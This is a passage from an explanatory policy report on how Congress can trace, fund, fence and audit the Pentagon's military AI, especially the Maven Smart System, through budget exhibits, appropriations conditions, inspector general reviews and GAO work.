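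The Pentagon then divided Project Maven. In October 2022, an official complained that Congress was holding up the transition (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took over detecting objects in images. It made its share, NGA Maven, a program of record on November 7, 2023, Defense Daily reported. A program of record has its own place in the president's budget and formal requirements to meet. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which Stanley now heads, runs the Maven Smart System.

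The Smart System's funding is now in a program called Mission Command Applications. Except for the 2024 forecast, the amounts below come from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $121.3 million, forecast in 2020 | Maven as a single program, before the split |
| 2025 | More than $103 million | Mission Command Applications |
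| 2026 | More than $240 million | Mission Command Applications |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion, requested | Mission Command Applications, including more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven |
| 2028 to 2031 | More than $1.9 billion a year, planned | Mission Command Applications |

The request for 2027 is about eight times the 2026 amount. In a March 9 memo, nine days into the Iran campaign, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered that the Smart System also become a program of record. He wrote that this status would provide "the stable funding and resourcing necessary" for its development, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Budget officials attributed the increase to this change. The forecast through 2031 suggests that the Pentagon expects to depend on the software for years, whatever happens in Iran.

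Officials describe the Smart System as "a cloud-based mission command application that aggregates thousands of discrete data streams." They write that the program pays for licenses, cloud computing, engineers who connect new sources of data, and other companies' applications that run on Maven. In the passages DefenseScoop quotes, they mention operations, planning and intelligence but not targets. A member of Congress who had only that description could reasonably think Maven is an office tool.

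The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) is even vaguer, with no program element under the secretary's office that has Maven in its title. The money is most likely in "JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities," named for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services. The $2.11 billion requested for that line matches the amount for Mission Command Applications. The two amounts differ in earlier years. The line had $568.6 million in 2026, more than twice the program's share, so it must pay for other work too. The Pentagon files the line under "management support," along with test ranges and studies.

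### Where the trail stops

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the part of Maven that detects objects, belongs to the intelligence community, and its budget book is classified. Its *Congressional Budget Justification Book* for fiscal 2015 was marked Top Secret, and the agency released the 514 pages, with redactions, only after a Freedom of Information Act request. If NGA treats its current book the same way, the public can see roughly what the Pentagon pays for the screen on which an officer views a possible target, but not what is spent on the models that detected the target or on testing them.

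The R-1 lists $8.96 billion for 2027 under "Classified Programs," with no description. Some of it may pay for AI, but the table doesn't show whether it does.

Contracts are a poor substitute for the missing budget detail. The Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year Maven contract with a ceiling of $480 million in May 2024 and raised the ceiling by $795 million a year later, to about $1.3 billion through 2029, according to MeriTalk. A ceiling is the most the government may order, so it does not show what the government has spent. The Pentagon wants more than $1.5 billion in 2027 to expand access to Maven, which is more than the contract allows through 2029. A committee could ask whether the Pentagon plans to raise the ceiling again or buy the software some other way.

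The Army's spending on Palantir software may also be hard to trace in budget documents. In July 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion, which combined 75 existing contracts, according to Tom's Hardware. If an Army unit bought software under the agreement with its own operating money, the cost would not appear in Mission Command Applications. The agreement probably saves the Army money and paperwork, but it also replaces 75 contracts that an outsider could have examined separately with one headline figure.

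### The fiscal 2027 request for AI and autonomy

The Pentagon sought $1.45 trillion for 2027, including $350 billion in mandatory funds. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $102.5 billion of those funds to "next generation technology and autonomy." The table combines the mandatory funds with the main discretionary requests in the R-1.

| Item | Requested for 2027 | Where the money sits |
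|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion, of which $1 billion is discretionary | Research account, as prototypes |
| Data centers and chips ("Sovereign AI Infrastructure") | $46 billion, all mandatory | $33.7 billion in procurement, $12.3 billion in operating funds |
| "AI-Enabled Deterrence" | $2.4 billion, all mandatory | A research line called "Multi-Domain Joint Operations" |
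| Command software, probably including Maven | $2.1 billion, all discretionary | Research account, as management support |
| "Alpha-1 Development Activities," including AI projects that the Pentagon wants to speed up | $1.5 billion, of which $500 million is mandatory | Research account |

The five items add up to about $107 billion, but that is not the total for military AI, because they leave out the AI in the services' own ships, aircraft and missiles and include much that is not AI.

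The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which coordinates the Pentagon's drone programs, shows both problems. It replaced an earlier drone effort called Replicator, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, which appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The mandatory part has five components:

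- $16.9 billion to buy drones and other uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- $14.4 billion for defenses against enemy drones
- $13.5 billion for a logistics network, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms
- $4.5 billion for the software that lets autonomous systems work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, training and exercises

More than half of the money is therefore for logistics and for shooting down enemy drones. Only the software, about 8 percent of the total, is clearly for autonomy, though some of the drones will also have autonomous functions. Newspaper reports of $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare could easily have misled readers.

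All five components are in a single research line for prototypes, though a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the money would cover procurement, operations, training and sustainment for all uncrewed systems. The single line helps Congress see total drone spending, which used to be scattered. But the account no longer shows whether the military is developing a system, buying it in bulk or using it. A committee could not tell from a $54.6 billion prototype line which autonomous drones were close enough to fielding to be due for any second senior review.

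The Pentagon discloses the least about "AI-Enabled Deterrence." It describes the $2.4 billion in one sentence, as money to "accelerate disruptive capabilities," and keeps the details classified. The research line that would receive the money had $3.3 million in 2026. Members of Congress with clearances may know what the money is for.

Almost all of these sums depended on a reconciliation bill. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that if Congress didn't approve the $350 billion, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Members' votes on ships and aircraft therefore also indirectly affected drone funding.

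### The Senate committee's response

In November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon's request had pushed core priorities into one-time mandatory spending for a second year, which left the budget process "disjointed." It especially criticized using one-time funds to start multiyear munitions contracts. It also noted that when Congress misses its deadline and extends the previous year's funding, the extension does not cover programs funded through reconciliation.

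The committee's best evidence was that the Pentagon had committed only half of the defense money in the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. This weakens the main argument for reconciliation, that it is fast.

These objections apply especially to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, because 98 percent of its request was mandatory spending and all of its 2026 money came from the 2025 law. The committee's bill contains only $514 million in mandatory spending in total, so the group's $53.6 billion would have needed a separate law. The committee still recommended nearly $92 billion more than the discretionary request for a list of priorities that includes drones and defenses against them.

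Reconciliation also gives Congress less information. For 2026, the R-1 labels discretionary amounts "enacted," meaning that Congress settled them, but labels reconciliation money "spend plan." The committee noted that the administration had sent details of its request somewhat more promptly, and it added several new budget and reporting requirements to get them sooner. Earlier details would help members check prices, but to learn about AI in targeting, the committee would have to ask for something more specific, such as a separate line for Maven and a description of what the software does at each step of the targeting cycle.

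### Why AI is hard to count

Searching the budget for the words "artificial intelligence" gives misleading results. The Alpha-1 line, whose title an outsider would not recognize, grew from $48.5 million in 2025 to $1.47 billion in the 2027 request. Over the same period, the research lines named after the Chief Digital and AI Office fell from about $350 million to $11 million, so anyone who tracked the office by name would think that the Pentagon was giving up on AI.

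Most software also comes as a subscription. When the Army buys missiles, the P-1 can list a number and a unit price. A Maven license covers mapping, planning, intelligence and targeting together, and the Pentagon's AI chief has boasted that it replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The military used Maven in both the 2021 evacuation of Kabul and the bombing of Iran. Nobody could say what share of the subscription paid for targeting, and there may be no definite share.

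Fast contracts also make it harder to track AI suppliers through budget documents. Stanley told the House subcommittee in May that his office can now award some agreements in as little as 45 days, a process that used to take years. He was referring to other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. The fiscal 2027 exhibits describe spending up to 17 months ahead, so the office can hire a supplier after Congress receives one set of exhibits and drop it before the next set arrives. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems while Grok was in use in Maven, and the budget line would have looked the same with either model.

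Operating funds are harder to follow than research or procurement funds because the Pentagon justifies them mainly by organization and activity. The $12.3 billion for AI infrastructure in the table is for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks. Money also moves between organizations. Stanley testified that his office was providing funds for AI tools at Indo-Pacific Command, so the command's own budget would not show the full cost. The GAO has found that the Pentagon's internal inventory of AI projects has not filled this gap.

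These practices have ordinary explanations. Subscriptions keep software current, quick agreements attract companies that avoid government work, and broad budget lines let managers respond to a war. Together they make AI spending hard to find, but the budget would look much the same if nobody was trying to hide anything. Either way, Congress cannot easily limit or set conditions on money that it cannot find.

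### What a budget line can answer

Budget documents can partly answer the first of the four questions, whether AI was used, by showing that a capability existed and which organization ran it. Sometimes this information is new to the public. DefenseScoop learned from the 2027 documents about a "Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative" and a browser-based command center for troops with poor connections. The Pentagon had disclosed little about either, and its spokesperson declined to add anything.

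Southern Command, which has led the boat strikes, asked Congress for $3 million more than its 2027 request to expand its use of Maven and "support increased mission sets," according to Bloomberg Law's *Southern Command Seeks to Boost Use of Palantir's Maven System* (2026). The request was in its unfunded priorities list, where commanders must tell Congress what they would buy with extra money. It shows that the headquarters responsible for the strikes already had Maven and wanted more of it, but not whether staff used Maven to pick out any of the boats. They could have been using it to follow shipping, plan patrols or track supplies.

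A budget request's size is not a reliable measure of its importance. A request for $3 million is tiny in a budget of more than a trillion dollars, but it bears more directly on who may have been killed with AI's help than the $46 billion for data centers.

A budget description may suggest where in the targeting cycle a system is used, as when NGA lists "target management" among the uses of its part of Maven. It cannot show what people did with the system's output or whether the output changed anything. Budgets reveal more about the use of munitions, because forces use them up and need to replace them. The 2027 request includes money for 685 Tomahawk cruise missiles and refers to depleted stockpiles, so a reader can infer that forces have fired many missiles. A strike doesn't use up Maven, so a reader can't infer from its price how much forces have used it.

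Computing costs are a partial exception, since they tend to rise with use. Mission Command Applications pays for cloud computing, and Stanley testified that daily AI data consumption had grown eightfold as the Pentagon supported the Iran campaign. If the Pentagon reported these costs by command and month, Congress could see when a headquarters began to rely heavily on AI. The figures would help members decide which command to question and about what period, though they would not identify individual strikes.

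Members can also check budget documents for missing funding. Officials promise in the 2027 documents to establish "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" for joint command software. Yet the request for the account that funds the Pentagon's independent testing office fell to $112 million, from $336 million in 2026. A little of that work seems to have moved to other lines, and the Pentagon asked for more than twice as much for research on testing technology. Even so, a committee asked to spend $2 billion on command software could reasonably want to know who will measure how often the software is wrong and which budget line will pay for that work.

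## Can Congress control military AI by limiting or withholding money?

Congress can use money as leverage even when it cannot tell exactly what the money buys. The Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out only what Congress has appropriated, so in principle Congress can end any military activity by refusing to fund it. The Congressional Research Service judged in *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970* (2007) that funding cutoffs had done far more than the War Powers Resolution to end or limit operations abroad. Those cutoffs applied to bombing and troops, which outsiders could see, but nobody outside a headquarters can see whether its staff used an AI system such as Maven on a given day.

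### Which limits bind by law

Congress has four main ways of putting conditions on defense money. The examples in the table, except for the withheld funds, come from the House Appropriations Committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), and from a summary by the committee's Democrats.

| Instrument | Example | What makes the Pentagon comply |
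|---|---|---|
| Ban on a purpose | "None of the funds" for partners fighting the Islamic State may buy or transfer shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles | Law |
| Withheld funds, or a "fence" | A quarter of a travel budget stays locked until Congress receives certain records | Law |
| Condition on a program | The secretary must give 15 days' written notice before committing money from that same fund, and report every quarter on whom it trained and where they operate | Law |
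| Committee approval of transfers | The Pentagon may move up to $3 billion between accounts, and waits for the committees' consent to large moves | Law for the ceiling, mostly custom for the consent |

An official who spends money despite a ban, or before a condition Congress set for its release is met, breaks the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending beyond what Congress has provided. The penalties include suspension, dismissal and prison, although prosecutions are practically unknown. The same restriction in a committee report is not legally binding unless the law adopts it.

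The custom of seeking committee approval for transfers is useful but fragile. A statute that made one committee's consent binding would conflict with *INS v. Chadha*, as concurrent resolutions do. The Pentagon usually waits for approval anyway, because it must ask the same committees for money the next year. But in 2019 it moved $1 billion toward a barrier on the Mexican border after two House chairmen had refused permission, and the committees could not stop it.

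### Cambodia, Somalia and Nicaragua

President Nixon sent ground troops into Cambodia in the spring of 1970. Senators John Sherman Cooper and Frank Church needed months to attach a ban on American troops there to a foreign aid package, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress is loath to pull purse strings*. By the time the ban became law, the troops had left. It did not cover aircraft, so the bombing continued for another two and a half years.

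Congress closed that gap in the summer of 1973. From August 15, "no funds herein or heretofore appropriated" could pay, directly or indirectly, for American combat in, over or off the shores of Cambodia, Laos, and North and South Vietnam. Nixon had vetoed an earlier cutoff days before. He signed this one because it was part of a stopgap spending law needed to keep the government running, and because it gave him six more weeks before the cutoff took effect. The bombing of Cambodia stopped on August 15.

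Congress limited money for the Somalia mission after 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense appropriations act signed on November 11 approved the use of forces for certain purposes, including combat. It cut off money for nearly all of those forces after March 31, 1994, unless Congress authorized more. President Clinton had already promised to withdraw by that date, so the law mainly made his promise hard to break. The troops left by the deadline.

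The Boland amendments, named for the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, were much less effective. In December 1982 Congress barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua." The CIA continued to support the Contras, the rebels fighting that government, and the administration said its purpose was only to stop arms from reaching El Salvador. In October 1984 Congress passed a stricter version that barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency involved in intelligence from supporting the rebels' military operations. National Security Council staff then funded the rebels with money from Saudi Arabia, private donors and secret arms sales to Iran, reasoning that the ban did not apply to the council because it was not an intelligence agency. Congress found out in late 1986, when the scheme became public.

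The difference is partly due to wording. The 1973 law banned an activity from a set date, no matter who carried it out or which appropriation funded it. The first Boland amendment banned spending for a particular purpose, so officials could describe their purpose differently. Visibility mattered at least as much, because reporters and Cambodians would have noticed American bombers after August 15, while the Contras' new funders could stay hidden for two years.

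Targeting software is closer to the Nicaraguan case on both counts. If Congress barred money for "autonomous targeting," the Pentagon could argue that its software isn't autonomous because an officer approves every target. A ban would be harder to evade if it named something an auditor can check. For example, Congress could forbid spending on any software that proposes targets unless the software records each proposal and the user's response.

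Appropriators have already tried to use money to control software. Shane (2025) reported in *House appropriators OK rebukes to recent DOD scandals in budget bill* that House appropriators approved language in June 2025 to block insecure communications, after senior officials had discussed strikes in Yemen on the commercial messaging app Signal. But removing a program takes time. Trump's order against Claude gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A funding ban on a targeting program would need a similar phase-out, and a war might end before the phase-out was complete.

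### The fence around the travel budget

In December 2025, Congress used a fence, a provision that withholds money until a condition is met, to get records of the strikes on suspected drug boats. Federal law already required the Pentagon to give the armed services committees its execute orders, the written orders that start an operation, within 15 days, but it had not done so for the boat strikes. The Pentagon had held at least 13 briefings, according to NewsNation's *Frustrated lawmakers hit Hegseth with ultimatum over boat strike videos*, but these did not satisfy the members who wanted to see the evidence themselves.

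The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 therefore provided that of the money for travel by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, "not more than 75 percent may be obligated or expended" until Hegseth supplied what Congress wanted. It covered several items:

- unedited video of strikes on designated terrorist organizations in Southern Command's area, for both armed services committees
- the execute orders behind the strikes
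- a report on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, which The Independent noted among the conditions

Accounts differ on how many orders Congress wanted. PBS's *What's in the massive spending bill giving the military more funding* mentioned the order for one strike, while the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY26 NDAA Highlights* described copies of all classified execute orders and unredacted video of every strike in Latin America. Headlines called the money Hegseth's travel budget, but the wording also covered his civilian staff.

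The House passed the bill 312 to 112 on December 10, the Senate passed it 77 to 20 on December 17, and Trump signed it the next day (Congressional Research Service (2026)). On December 16, before the bill became law, Hegseth said that members of both committees would see the full video of the September 2 attack on December 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth to Share Venezuela Boat Strike Video With More Lawmakers* (2025). Admiral Frank Bradley, who had ordered a second strike that killed survivors, would brief them. Hegseth again refused to distribute the video more widely.

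Members thus gained access to one video of one of the campaign's many attacks. It is uncertain how much the fence contributed, because members of both parties were already pressing for public release and critics were alleging a war crime. It is not public whether the Pentagon later supplied the remaining footage and orders or lost any travel money. The best evidence that the fence fell short is that senators tried again in June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft NDAA for fiscal 2027 that would let Hegseth spend no more than 25 percent of his travel budget until the committees received unedited boat strike video, according to Particle's *Senate Panel Moves to Withhold 75% of Hegseth's Travel Funds*. The draft would also require the full, unredacted investigations of the school strike in Minab, with supporting documents.

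The larger fence corrects a weakness of the first by restricting travel earlier in the fiscal year. An office that spends its travel budget at a steady rate takes nine months to use 75 percent of it, so the 2025 law would not have stopped any trips until about the end of June 2026. The fiscal year ended three months later, and the authority to commit that year's travel money normally ended with it. The Pentagon could have kept the videos and lost only one summer of travel. If the same office could spend only 25 percent of its budget, it would run out by the end of December.

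Senators seem to favor this method. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found many travel restrictions in the Senate bill that would last until officials met set objectives. But Senate Democrats blocked the bill on July 14 to protest the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). This delayed the provision that would have required the release of records of that war's most notorious strike.

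### Could a fence extract AI targeting records?

A fence, which withholds money until a condition is met, works best for obtaining a record that already exists and that Congress can identify. The boat footage met both conditions because the drone's camera had recorded it and members could tell edited video from unedited. For a Maven-assisted strike, the equivalent would be a log of what the system proposed and how the user checked it. If the software did not save that log, withholding money could not produce it.

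Congress would therefore need two steps. It would first require the program's software to keep such logs and bar funding for unrecorded use after a set date. It could then withhold money until it received copies. The Minab provision may test a shortcut, since an investigation's supporting documents could include software logs if the investigators collected them.

The number of cases also differs. A committee can watch several dozen videos, but it could not read the files on 13,000 targets. It could instead request everything on a random sample of perhaps 200. The committee should draw the sample itself, because officials would have a strong incentive to choose favorable cases.

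The effect also depends on which money Congress withholds. Withholding travel money inconveniences the people who decide on disclosure and takes nothing from the troops. Withholding part of the $2 billion requested for Mission Command Applications would get more attention from Palantir and the managers who hold the logs, but it could also delay corrections to software in daily use. Congress could withhold only the money for expanding access to Maven until it received the records. Current users would keep their access, but the Pentagon could not add more users in the meantime.

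If Congress withholds money until the Pentagon delivers its records, someone must decide whether the records are complete. If the secretary of defense makes that decision, he can release the money by certifying an incomplete file. The Government Accountability Office could compare a sample of the delivered logs with the originals, which is a more realistic task for auditors than judging whether each strike was wise.

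Even a good funding fence would yield mostly classified records, which the committees would read in secret. The committees would still know more than the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee said they knew in March 2026. For particular strikes, they could answer the first three of the four questions, but not the fourth, whether the software changed who was hit.

### The fiscal 2027 spending bills

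Appropriators have so far dealt with AI mostly by deciding how much to spend on it. The House bill provides $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026). The committee's Democrats point out that the bill also allows $1 billion in cuts on the assumption that AI will save that much.

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill on November 16, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. *Defense, 2027*, the summary by the committee's Republicans, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Its passage on drones gives amounts and purposes but mentions no limit on autonomy or requirement for human control. Any such limit would normally be among the general provisions, a list of rules toward the end of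 a defense bill, where one clause can govern every program in the bill.

The most explicit rules on human judgment are in the Senate's policy bill, as Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A policy bill can also carry a funding ban. An amendment that Representative Valerie Foushee filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 shows how to word one for AI. It would bar money to "procure, develop, deploy, operate, or make available for use" certain AI systems, including any used for domestic surveillance that requires a warrant. The long list of verbs matters because the Pentagon's budget now pays for buying and operating drones from a research line, so a ban on procurement alone might not apply. The amendment also covers money "otherwise made available" to the department, which would include money from outside the yearly spending bills.

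### Does the money get around the limit?

Money is interchangeable, so a department that loses funds for one purpose can often pay for it from somewhere else. With Maven, for example, Army units may be able to buy Palantir software with their own operating money. The usual solution is to restrict spending on a particular use, whatever the source of the money. The 1973 law worked this way, and a similar ban would cover operating money as well as research money. The Contra case shows that money from outside the government can still get around such a ban. A foreign donor seems unlikely to sponsor Maven, but a company might offer free trials of a model. A rule that forbids the use itself would cover trials that a ban limited to spending could miss.

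Stopgap funding can delay new limits on military AI. A continuing resolution usually extends the previous year's conditions along with its money, so a ban on a kind of AI could be a year out of date by the time it took effect. Fiscal 2025 was the first full year the military had ever spent under a continuing resolution, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Congress can still add new limits to a stopgap law if enough members insist, and the president has little choice about signing it. Congress used this method to end the bombing of Cambodia.

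Reconciliation money is a bigger gap because a limit on funds "made available by this Act" does not apply to it. Such money paid for the whole autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2026. The Senate committee's 2027 bill would move nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time request into regular appropriations, where the yearly bill's restrictions would apply to it.

Presidents object to such limits because the Constitution makes them commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *CRS Views Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations* explains that lawyers broadly agree Congress cannot "direct campaigns" but can regulate the conduct of hostilities to some degree. A law that forbade striking a particular city tomorrow would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A law that refused money for targeting software without an activity log would be much safer, since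 it concerns equipment and the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. Demanding records of a past strike hardly directs a campaign, though the president might still invoke executive privilege. He can also sign the law while declaring that he will read it narrowly, and Congress would then depend on withholding money again to enforce it.

The strongest objection is that politics makes Congress very unlikely to cut off AI targeting completely while forces are fighting. Congress cut aid to South Vietnam only after American forces had withdrawn, and when Saigon fell in 1975, many people accused Congress of losing the war. Few members want to face that charge, and a vote to switch off Maven during a military campaign would invite it. Commanders would say, perhaps correctly, that losing Maven put Americans in danger.

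The objection has much less force against withholding money for travel or new licenses until a condition is met. Republican leaders in both chambers let the travel provision stay in a bill that passed with large majorities, even though it targeted their own party's defense secretary. Members who would never vote to ground a weapon were willing to restrict his staff's travel until he showed them a video.

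## What can inspectors general and government auditors find out?

Withholding money might make the Pentagon hand over its records, but the Department of Defense inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would still have to read them, question the staff who wrote them and notice what is missing. Both have examined military AI several times since 2020, but neither appears to have published a report on how AI was used in a strike.

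### What the inspector general can demand

The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoW OIG, called DoD OIG before the department adopted its newer name) to access the personnel and materials it decides it needs, as the office reminded officials in its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). Its staff hold clearances, so secrecy alone does not keep them from reading a targeting file.

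The Defense Department's inspector general can subpoena documents from companies. Section 408 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* also lets the office subpoena witnesses other than federal employees, a power few other inspectors general have. It could compel a Palantir engineer to testify about how Maven records a user's clicks. To question an officer who used Maven, it has to rely on the department's rules about cooperating with investigators.

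The inspector general reports to Congress every six months. If the office finds an especially serious problem, the secretary of defense must forward its report to Congress within seven days. But the office can only recommend changes. It publishes a list of recommendations that the department has not yet carried out, which members of Congress can ask about.

### What the secretary can block

The head of a federal department normally may not stop an inspector general's audit, but the secretary of defense can if the work requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. In those cases, the secretary may forbid the inspector general to start or finish an inquiry, see particular information or issue a subpoena if he determines that national security requires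 it.

An inquiry into how staffs chose targets in Iran would need operational plans and intelligence, so Hegseth could block it. If he did, the inspector general would have to send a statement to the armed services committees and the main oversight committees within 30 days, and Hegseth would have to give them his reasons within another 30. But Congress would get no notice if an inspector general, expecting a refusal, never proposed the inquiry.

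### Oversight of the Iran campaign

Congress created a separate oversight system for long operations abroad. Once an overseas contingency operation lasts more than 60 days, the chair of the council of inspectors general has 30 days to name a lead inspector general from the Pentagon, the State Department or the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID). Section 419 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code requires the lead inspector general to plan oversight of "all aspects" of the operation and publish quarterly reports on it. These requirements apply whether or not the operation counts as "hostilities", so presidents cannot avoid them with the arguments they use to avoid the war powers deadline.

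The Iran campaign came under this system on May 12, 2026, when the council's chair, Cheryl Mason, chose the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, according to USAID OIG's *Inspectors General Initiate Coordinated Oversight for Operation Epic Fury*. Her letter to him cited a classified Pentagon letter of May 4, KPAX reported. The appointment was not widely known at first. On May 28, 16 days after Mason chose Moring, the Office of Sen. Tammy Duckworth (2026) released a demand that she make an appointment.

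The first quarterly report, DoW OIG's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), covers the period up to June 30 and is dated September 14. By then fighting had resumed and the second 60-day window under the War Powers Resolution had closed. The inspectors general reported that the war had cost an estimated $33.4 billion, two-thirds of it for munitions. They counted 14 Americans dead and 417 wounded.

The inspectors general also contradicted the White House. On May 1 Trump had told Congress that hostilities with Iran "have terminated", but they wrote that at the end of June "hostilities continued". Members arguing that the 60-day limit still applied could have used that sentence in June, but did not get it until September.

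The report's chapters cover the mission and its resources, American losses, and diplomatic and economic activity. None is about targeting, AI or harm to Iranian civilians. The law leaves the choice of topics to the inspectors general, requiring a quarterly report "on the contingency operation" without listing what must be in it. Moring could add a chapter on targeting software to the next report without new authority, unless Hegseth blocked the work.

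Inspectors general can embarrass the Pentagon about this war when they look into a subject. In September, one of their reports described gaps in medical evacuation across the Middle East (Tucker, 2026, *Iran strikes exposed gaps in medical evacuation ops across Middle East*).

### What inspectors general have examined about AI

In June 2020, DoD OIG's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* reviewed the Pentagon's progress in writing rules for AI and how well it protected AI data from cyberattack. The audit covered the department's AI center, several of its components and some contractors. The auditors recommended a standard definition of AI, a process to track AI programs accurately and better data sharing, according to C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020).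 DoD OIG also recommended that the services monitor their networks for unusual activity and secure their server racks. The recommendation on tracking matters most for Congress, because a department without a reliable list of its AI programs cannot reliably report where it used them.

The next review, DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), examined whether the Army offices and the Maven team had monitored the project's contracts according to purchasing rules. Its objective did not include checking whether the software identified objects correctly. The offices and the team had followed the rules for four contracts and a cooperative agreement but had not documented their method, MeriTalk reported. The evaluators worried that the knowledge would be lost when the project moved to new owners, a transfer that took place later that year. They recommended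 that the team formalize its procedures, and the team showed that it had begun to do so, according to C4ISRNET.

In 2024 evaluators planned to study the policies of the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Maven Smart System, and how the office developed and bought AI. They found the policies so far behind schedule that they dropped the second subject and said they would consider it for a future evaluation. This was a reasonable decision about priorities, but it meant that they did not examine the products themselves 15 months before the Iran war. From documents and interviews, they established that a directive defining the office's role, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. DoD OIG (2024) closed one recommendation, on a plan for carrying out the AI strategy, and left the one on the directive open.

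The review most closely related to targeting came out on February 10, 2026, 18 days before the bombing of Iran began. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) had opened it on their own initiative, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*. They assessed how well NGA had brought Maven into its work and supplied it to the military. The full report is classified. According to the public summary in NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the agency had made significant progress and put Maven into operational use at combatant commands, but it had no formal process for deciding which Maven capabilities to develop or sustain first. The inspectors general recommended that it create one. DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, the public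 record of the report, lists one recommendation, which is classified and open.

The summary contains no error rate or mention of a strike. The classified report might contain either, though the stated objective concerned integration, not accuracy. Members of the defense committees can ask to read it.

NGA's inspector general also began two classified projects in March 2026, just after the bombing started, on the agency's support to "the targeting enterprise" and to combatant commands. Both are management alerts, which inspectors general generally use for problems that cannot wait for a full evaluation. Their objectives are secret, and they may have nothing to do with AI. NGA supplies imagery and target locations as well as Maven's object detection, and a fault in any of these could have prompted an alert.

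On June 29, 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general began checking whether officials had acted on open recommendations on AI from five earlier reports, including the ones on Maven and the AI office. The directive due in 2022 was apparently still unfinished four years later. Other recent work is further from combat. In September 2025, DoD OIG (2025) announced an evaluation of AI in recruits' medical screening. MeriTalk reported that the inspector general's auditors also found weak security controls on Advana, the department's main data platform. Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML* describes a planned review of AI in signals intelligence, which could be closer to combat because intercepted communications help identify targets.

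The public record mostly covers whether the Pentagon has policies, plans and procedures for AI, with very little on whether the AI works. Evaluators can check whether a directive was issued by its deadline, but to judge a target recommendation they would need the intelligence behind it and someone qualified to assess it.

### What the GAO has found

The GAO has a legal right to most agency records and gives priority to requests from committee leaders of both parties. The top Democrat on a committee can therefore ask for a review even when the Republican chairman isn't interested. Adam Smith, for example, could ask the GAO to pursue the questions about AI that House Democrats sent to Hegseth in March 2026. The GAO's access is weakest for intelligence, because it cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence.

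In 2022 the GAO examined the Pentagon's attempt to list its AI projects. A first count had identified 685, but it left out classified projects and those paid for with operating funds. It probably missed much of the AI that commands use in war, since they buy much of their software with operating funds. The GAO recommended a plan with milestones for completing the inventory.

In 2023 the GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. It recommended that the Chief Digital and AI Office write that guidance and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own. Such guidance affects oversight because contracts determine who owns the data a system generates. If the government has no right to a vendor's activity logs, an auditor may need a subpoena to see how analysts used the software. The GAO publishes the status of each recommendation, so a committee can check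 before a budget hearing whether the Pentagon has acted.

The GAO examined AI purchasing again in a 2026 report covering the whole government, summarized in Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Army officials told the auditors that some proposed licenses for AI on the XM-30, a planned combat vehicle, would cost about $300,000 per vehicle each year. Officials connected with an Army AI project warned that agencies often underestimate the continuing cost of the infrastructure. The Pentagon's budget exhibits leave out this kind of price information.

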